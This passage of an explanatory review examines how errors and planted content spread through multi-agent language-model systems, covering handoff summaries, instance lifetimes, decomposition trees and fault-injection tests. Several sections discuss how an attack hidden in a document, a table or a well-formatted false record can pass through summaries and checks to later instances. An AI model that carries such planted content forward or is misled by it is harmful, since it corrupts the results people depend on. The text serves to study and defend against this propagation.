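If c is 1% and r is 10%, about 9% of pages are corrupt at any time, and extra visits don't lower this share. If r rises to 50%, the share falls to 2%. The model and its numbers are invented. In the relay, a ten-minute visit evidently had almost no chance of repairing the faulty line, and more visits of the same kind would probably have made no difference. A recovering replica is much more likely to repair its data, because it doesn't need to understand them to detect that they differ from the other replicas' data.

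Workers who never see the whole tree may also miss inconsistencies between pages. To address this, Ought suggests a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data that an instance can examine. The instance could then ask others to look for contradictions, or look up why a question was asked without asking its parent. In the tram tree, it might find that the maintenance budget assumes a far more expensive tunnel than the construction estimate does.

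But the tree may be too large for one instance to read, so workers would have to examine it piece by piece, with the same narrow views that caused the trouble. Ought acknowledges that a system might already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before it could use the command to improve. The command also lets any instance read text that came from page 40, which had so far stayed within one branch.

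### A lasting coordinator with short-lived coders

*CodeDelegator* (Fei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which only one instance, the Delegator, keeps its memory between subtasks. The Delegator plans the work but never writes or runs code. For each subtask it starts a fresh instance, called a Coder, which writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, up to 20 times. The Coder sees neither the Delegator's planning nor other Coders' work.

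The handoffs have a fixed form. The Delegator sends the goal, references to the data the Coder may use, and a description of the output it expects. The Coder returns whether it succeeded, references to its results, a short summary and, if it failed, a diagnosis. Everything else disappears, including the failed attempts. The Delegator can then accept the result, try again with a new Coder and a clearer description, or change the plan. Accepted results go into a lasting workspace as actual data, such as a table of prices, so later Coders don't have to rely on a description.

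The comparison systems, ReAct and CodeAct, each keep a whole task in one context. ReAct calls one tool at a time, while CodeAct writes programs that can call several. In a preliminary test on 50 airline customer-service tasks, CodeAct's longer runs failed more often on easy and hard tasks, but not on medium ones. Fei and colleagues attribute this to old error messages crowding the context. They grouped the tasks by difficulty to rule out the simpler explanation that harder tasks both take longer and fail more often, but difficulty can still vary within a group.

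The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Figures in brackets are for tasks solved in all of four attempts.

| Test and model | ReAct | CodeAct | CodeDelegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.6 (58.8) | 70.2 (47.0) | 82.0 (57.0) |
| Airline service, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.5 (36.0) | 59.0 (32.0) | 63.5 (46.0) |
| Retail service, GPT-5 | 78.7 (58.8) | 75.0 (57.1) | 80.9 (60.5) |
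| Airline service, GPT-5 | 57.0 (42.0) | 56.5 (40.0) | 62.0 (42.0) |
| 127 tasks with files, websites and databases, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 38.4 |

CodeDelegator solved the most tasks on average in every row, but its lead over ReAct in customer service was only two to five points. When a task had to succeed four times out of four, ReAct tied it in one case and narrowly beat it in another. CodeDelegator's advantage was much clearer on the 127 tasks in the last row, where an agent gets its instructions once and then works alone.

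Two reduced versions of the system help explain that result. When the instances exchanged ordinary text without the fixed forms and the shared workspace, the score on the 127 tasks fell by 4.7 points. When a single agent did all the work, still with a list of subtasks and some of the data management, the score was 10.5 points below the full system's. So separating the contexts added about six points, and the forms and workspace added nearly five. That suggests designers should put almost as much effort into what passes between instances as into keeping them fresh.

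The exception was the tasks that used PostgreSQL, a database program, where ReAct solved 52.4%, CodeDelegator 41.7% and CodeAct 36.2%. Fei and colleagues think this is because a program can fail halfway through a series of changes and leave the database in an inconsistent state, while ReAct makes one change at a time. If so, starting a fresh Coder does little to help, because it has a clean context but a half-changed database, and only a brief diagnosis of what the previous Coder did.

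Corruption can still persist in the Delegator's context and in the workspace. The Delegator judges a subtask mainly by the Coder's report and conditions on the output. In an example from the paper, a Coder cleans a table of prices, and the Delegator is told that the table now has 821 rows, no missing prices and amounts in dollars. A table converted at the wrong exchange rate could meet all these conditions. Later Coders would then work with it directly, and no error message would alert the Delegator. The Delegator is also the longest-lived instance in the system, with a limit of 100 rounds of delegation, and the whole task depends on its plan.

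Its narrow view gives it some protection. It sees mostly the table's size, type and a few sample values, so an attack hidden deep in a table may never enter its context. But a Coder that prints the table would read the attack and could pass it on in its summary. Fei and colleagues tested the system's capability but not its resistance to attacks, so how much protection the narrow view gives is unknown.

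### A summary without a second copy

A recovering replica also depends on data from before its restart, but it can check that data against the other replicas' copies. The Delegator cannot check its journal this way, because one Coder wrote each summary, the system deleted the record behind it, and no other instance did the same work.

Running three Delegators side by side would not easily supply one. They might divide the task differently in the first minute, and their journals would then describe different jobs. Copying the work at the handoff would be more practical. Before the system deletes a Coder's record, three fresh instances could each summarise it, and the Delegator could accept only statements that appear in at least two of the summaries. If each summary had a 10% chance of containing a particular error, independently of the others, the error would get through 2.8% of the time.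 That rate would rise back towards 10% if the instances were copies of one model and misread the same passage, and any attack in the record would reach all three.

A summary can also cite its source. "The tunnel costs 30 million (page 40)" is barely longer than the figure alone, and any later instance can ask a fresh one to reread the page. This only works while the source exists, so it works for the tram report but not for a Coder's failed attempts, which will be gone.

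Fei and colleagues defend deleting old traces because they harm the Delegator's planning. That is a good reason to keep the traces out of the Delegator's context, but it doesn't require destroying them. The system could store them on a disk that no instance reads by default, much as Castro and Liskov's operators can keep backups that a replica cannot overwrite. To check a doubtful summary, the Delegator could have a fresh instance compare one claim with the record and answer only yes or no. That instance would be exposed to whatever had misled the Coder, but it could pass on very little of it.

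## How long an instance should live

If the city gives its tram report to a series of fresh instances, someone has to decide how long each one should run before handing over to the next. Frequent handoffs lose information, while long lives let mistakes and clutter build up in the context. Operators of replicated computers face a similar choice, because frequent recoveries shorten the window of vulnerability but slow the service.

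### A formula for the best lifetime

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh these losses against each other. They consider a job in which every step must be right, and give each step a cost

g = −log(1 − ε)

where ε is the probability that the step fails. For small probabilities the two numbers are nearly equal, so a 1% risk costs about 0.01. Costs are convenient because they add up. If they come to G over the whole job, the job succeeds with probability e^(−G).

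In the simplest version of the model, each step adds k tokens to the instance's context, and a step's penalty rises by λ for every token in that context. Each handoff adds a penalty h for information missing from the summary.

Suppose each instance lives for m steps. Its own work adds about km/2 tokens to its context on average, which costs λkm/2 per step. A handoff costs h once every m steps, or h/m per step. Longer lives raise the cost of context and lower the cost of handoffs, and in a long job the sum is smallest when the two are equal:

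m = √(2h / λk)

Because of the square root, an instance should live only twice as long when a handoff loses four times as much. If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and there is no reason to replace the instance.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with an instance that checks a ledger, one entry per step. They chose the numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each entry adds 400, and a summary takes 300. A step costs 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token, and a handoff costs 0.02. A single instance then has a failure risk of about 1% on the first entry, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. The formula gives a best lifetime of about 4.5 steps. For a ledger of 100 entries, the model gives these chances of finishing without a mistake:

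| Steps each instance lives | Chance of a perfect ledger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% |
| 100 (a single instance) | 0.002% |

Replacing the instance after every entry is about as bad as replacing it after every 20. Even with the best lifetime, a job this long fails five times out of six, so it would also need checks or votes.

In shorter ledgers, a single instance may be the better choice. One-step instances overtake it only when the ledger has at least 22 entries, whereas five-step instances do so at eight. Someone who tested only one-step instances could therefore wrongly conclude that fresh instances don't help. Anchan and Sen also describe a case where the penalty for a long context eventually levels off. There, one-step instances never catch up with a single agent, but two-step instances always outperform it from 28 steps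 onwards because they need half as many handoffs.

### A test with generated ledgers

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds that set money aside. Some later entries released a hold or reversed a payment but gave only its identifier, so the instance had to find the amount in its context or in its predecessor's note.

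One study compared a single instance that handled the whole ledger with a chain of instances that handled five entries each. At each handoff, the outgoing instance wrote a note of about 300 tokens listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions.

To make a prediction, Anchan and Sen measured the effects of context length and handoffs separately. The single instance failed on 2.7% of entries when its context held under 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. For handoffs, they had an instance process twelve entries, then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once with a fresh instance that had only the note. Leaving out fees, the fresh instance made fewer mistakes (2.0% against 5.2%), but the improvement was smaller than the measured effect of context length implied. They count this shortfall, plus a small allowance for notes that get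 the balance wrong, as the loss from a handoff, which came to 0.036.

They predicted from these measurements that the chain would overtake the single instance at 10 entries. They then ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table shows the share of ledgers in which every entry except the fees was right and every note passed on the balance correctly.

| Entries | Single instance, predicted | Single instance, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
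|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain did better at every length, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. The chain also got the final balance right more often, 64% of the time compared with 49% at 20 entries, and 10% compared with zero at 100.

The agreement for the single instance means little, because the prediction came from the same runs. The chain's success rate is a stronger test, although Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete. All three ledger lengths were also well past the predicted crossover, so the experiment doesn't show where the crossover is.

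The experiment provides even less evidence about the best lifetime, because it tested only a lifetime of five steps. Its estimates imply an optimum of about 4.8 steps, but the 95% interval for the loss from a handoff runs from −0.10 to 0.18. The best lifetime would be one step if the true loss were zero and about eleven steps if it were 0.18.

The fees, which Anchan and Sen left out of the prediction, show how an error can outlast the instance that made it. A fee is a percentage of the current balance, so an instance that inherits a wrong balance will usually get the fee wrong too. In the chain, the share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten entries to 72% after the fiftieth, even though every instance was fresh. When the incoming balance was correct, instances got only 8 of 146 fees wrong. The instances had hardly become worse at calculating fees, but more of them started from a wrong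 balance.

### When a restart costs more than it saves

A shorter context doesn't always help. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks such as tracking account balances. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But as tasks grew longer, success fell faster when the system kept only a short record of the current state and the most recent turns than when it kept the full history. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with running totals, where the latest total contained everything the model needed. Mittal's models may have still needed something the short record left out, which Mittal suggests was their own earlier reasoning. In the formula, that would count as a large loss at each handoff.

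Some of this expense comes from repeating work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a system in which a subagent works for ten turns, after which its parent chooses whether to resume it or start a new one with an empty context. New subagents searched a library of mathematical results 1.95 times per turn, compared with 0.55 for resumed ones, and submitted code less than half as often. The paper infers that the new subagents had to rediscover what the first one had learned. But resumed subagents were also further along, so they would probably have searched less anyway. The paper proposes starting new subagents from a saved point in the earlier work, much like the snapshots in Christiano's design.

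In other jobs, a brief report seems to be enough. *RobotUse* (2026) compares a system that gives parts of a robot task to subagents with a single agent that does everything in one conversation. The subagents succeeded in 45.0% of 120 episodes and the single agent in 40.8%. The difference of five episodes could easily be chance, but the single agent used 4.9 times as many tokens. A designer might therefore choose short-lived instances to save money, even if they didn't improve the results.

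Instances can have different lifetimes. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes Engram, which replaces an agent when it has run out of productive ideas. The agent saves its code, logs and results in an archive and writes a summary for its successor. Waiting until then avoids interrupting an agent that is still making progress, but an instance misled by page 40 may look productive while it builds on a false price, so a fixed upper limit is still useful. Sousa and colleagues kept scheduled recoveries alongside recovery on suspicion for the same reason.

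### Adding corruption to the formula

Anchan and Sen's model treats each failure as a separate mistake, but a corrupted instance stays corrupted until it ends. Lasting corruption is easy to add to the model, although the extension has no published source. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of corrupting the instance, as in the earlier 1,000-step calculation.

If every step must be right, the first corruption ruins the job, so it doesn't matter how long the corruption lasts. Corruption adds 0.001 to the chance of failure at each step, whatever the lifetime. For the illustrative ledger of 100 entries, this lowers the chance of success from 16.2% to 14.6% with five-step lives and from 4.8% to 4.4% with one-step lives. The best lifetime is still four or five steps.

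Corruption favours shorter lives when the job can survive some corrupted steps. Suppose again that the steps answer separate letters from residents. A corruption then spoils about half an instance's letters on average. If q is the chance of corruption per step and every new instance starts clean, the best lifetime becomes approximately

m = √(2h / (λk + q))

With the costs from the ledger example, the best lifetime falls from 4.5 steps to 3.7 when q is 0.1%, and to 1.8 when q is 1%.

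Notes can also carry corruption to the next instance. If each note does so with probability a, the q in the formula becomes q(1 + a)/(1 − a). If a is one half and q is 0.1%, the best lifetime falls further, to 2.8 steps. It falls because, in this model, every handoff is another chance for the corruption to disappear. That is plausible for an instance that has become confused, since its confusion may not carry over into a summary. But a false tunnel price is likely to pass through every note, in which case frequent handoffs don't help.

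Voting has a larger effect. Suppose three instances do each stretch of the 100-entry ledger and the majority result goes to the next three. If all their failures are independent, including those caused by the notes and by corruption, the ledger comes out right about 76% of the time when instances live for one or two steps, 62% when they live for five, and 34% when they live for ten. Voting therefore shortens the best lifetime from four or five steps to one or two, which is close to MAKER's practice of voting on every move. It also takes three times as many calls, and it helps less if the instances are copies of one model.

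### How much reaches the root

A tree can also limit how much each instance reads by adding levels. In a single-author preprint, Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, calculates what this does to the findings at the bottom of the tree. The model assumes that an instance that reads b items passes on each one with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

where C is the chance that a single item survives one summary, and δ measures how quickly items crowd one another out. A parent's instructions to a child are understood correctly with probability μ. If a tree has k levels and N findings, each instance reads N^(1/k) items. The expected number of findings in the final answer is

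C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Smaller contexts don't reduce the total loss from crowding, because they make the tree deeper and the smaller loss occurs at more levels. Each extra level also adds another summary and another set of instructions that can go wrong. He estimates C at 0.57, μ at 0.94 and δ at 0.34, so every extra level loses about 46% of the findings that would otherwise have arrived.

In return, the root reads less, which matters because it outlives every other instance. The table below gives estimates for 1,000 findings. Its last column assumes that 0.1% of the items an instance reads are false.

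| Levels | Findings in the final answer | Items the root reads | Chance that none of them is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2 | 29 | 32 | 97% |
| 3 | 16 | 10 | 99% |

One way to compare the trees is to multiply the number of findings by the chance that the root stays clean, as He does. By this measure, two levels score highest at 28, compared with 20 for one level and 15 for three. The best number of levels grows slowly with the size of the job. With 2% of items false, the best number is two for 100 findings and four for a million.

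The last column probably makes deep trees look better than they are, because it gives a summary the same chance of being false as a single finding. A summary of 32 findings can repeat a mistake from any of them. If instances pass on false findings as readily as true ones, the root reads on average one false finding with one level, about 0.18 with two levels, and about 0.07 with three. The model implies 0.03 for two levels and 0.01 for three.

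Even this smaller reduction comes from dropping true and false findings at the same rate, so what the root reads is no more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the instances below the root reject a larger share of false findings than of true ones. The tree still keeps the original wording of page 40 away from the root, which may stop an attack that depends on that wording.

The score also treats one false item as if it ruined the whole job. He admits this is too harsh, because one wrong fact in a long context often does little damage.

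The constants are uncertain too. The 57% comes from 550 searches by a research agent that each returned a single result, not from summaries. It is the share of those searches in which the agent named the result in its next turn, so an agent that sensibly ignored an irrelevant page counts as having lost a finding. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, the agent named about a third of them regardless of the number, which doesn't fit the δ of 0.34. That value comes from whether the agent ever used a source later on.

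The estimate that about 6% of instructions go astray relies on records of 1,012 runs, each labeled with the kinds of failure in it. Those labels describe whole runs, so He had to infer the rate per instruction from how failures increased with the number of handoffs. Only one of the software frameworks varied enough to show this increase clearly.

These figures may be reasonable for open-ended research, but they would be far too pessimistic for a tree that passes three construction costs up in a fixed form. MAKER could not have completed a million handoffs if each had lost even a small fraction of the disks' positions. If an instance can reliably keep everything from, say, ten replies, then under the model it should get about ten.

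Existing systems don't seem to decide when to start a new instance by how full the context is. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex started a subagent. Those that did tended to start one early, and each doubling of the material already in context lowered the odds of starting one by about 3%. This is only weak evidence that the agents ignore how full their context is, because some long sessions may have involved jobs that nobody would have divided.

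### A tax decision divided among one to five workers

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, varied only the number of workers sharing a job. The job was to determine value-added tax on 40 artificial sales, most of them across borders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to classify the goods or services, choose the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide who owes the tax. An ordinary program passed structured records between the workers and checked the records' format and consistency. Santos ran every case five times under each arrangement.

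Santos also ran the cases with three kinds of fault. In one, a worker's call timed out and the program had to retry it. In another, the tool for looking up tax rates failed briefly in eight cases, with no clear effect on accuracy. In the third, a false record replaced the result of one decision. The record had the correct format and cited a plausible rule.

| Workers | Accuracy without faults | After a timeout | After a false record |
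|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 88.0% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 77.5% | 31.0% |

Without faults, two or three workers did best, as one would expect if very broad and very narrow jobs both cause errors. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong answers first went wrong at the choice of country, and using two workers eliminated these errors. With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong answers first went wrong at the last decision, where one worker had to combine records the others had produced.

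But the study is small, and the six-point lead over five workers could be chance. The lead also fell short of the standard Santos had set in advance for calling a middle number best. A separately tuned single agent that used nearly as many tokens as the two workers scored 76.5%, and the difference between it and them could also be chance.

Timeouts did little harm in any arrangement. The single worker became 16 points more accurate after a timeout, but it also used nearly three times as many tokens. Santos thinks it benefited from making several complete attempts, with the program's checks rejecting some of the bad ones. If so, a restart can improve an answer even when nothing was corrupt, provided something checks the new attempt.

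The false record lowered accuracy by 31.5 points with one worker and by 46 to 48.5 points when several shared the job. It usually passed the program's checks, and later workers treated it as established. In about 78% of cases a repair eventually replaced the record, but other workers might already have used it, and the replacement could also be wrong. A price of 30 million for the tram tunnel would cause the same problem if it were in the right format and had a page reference.
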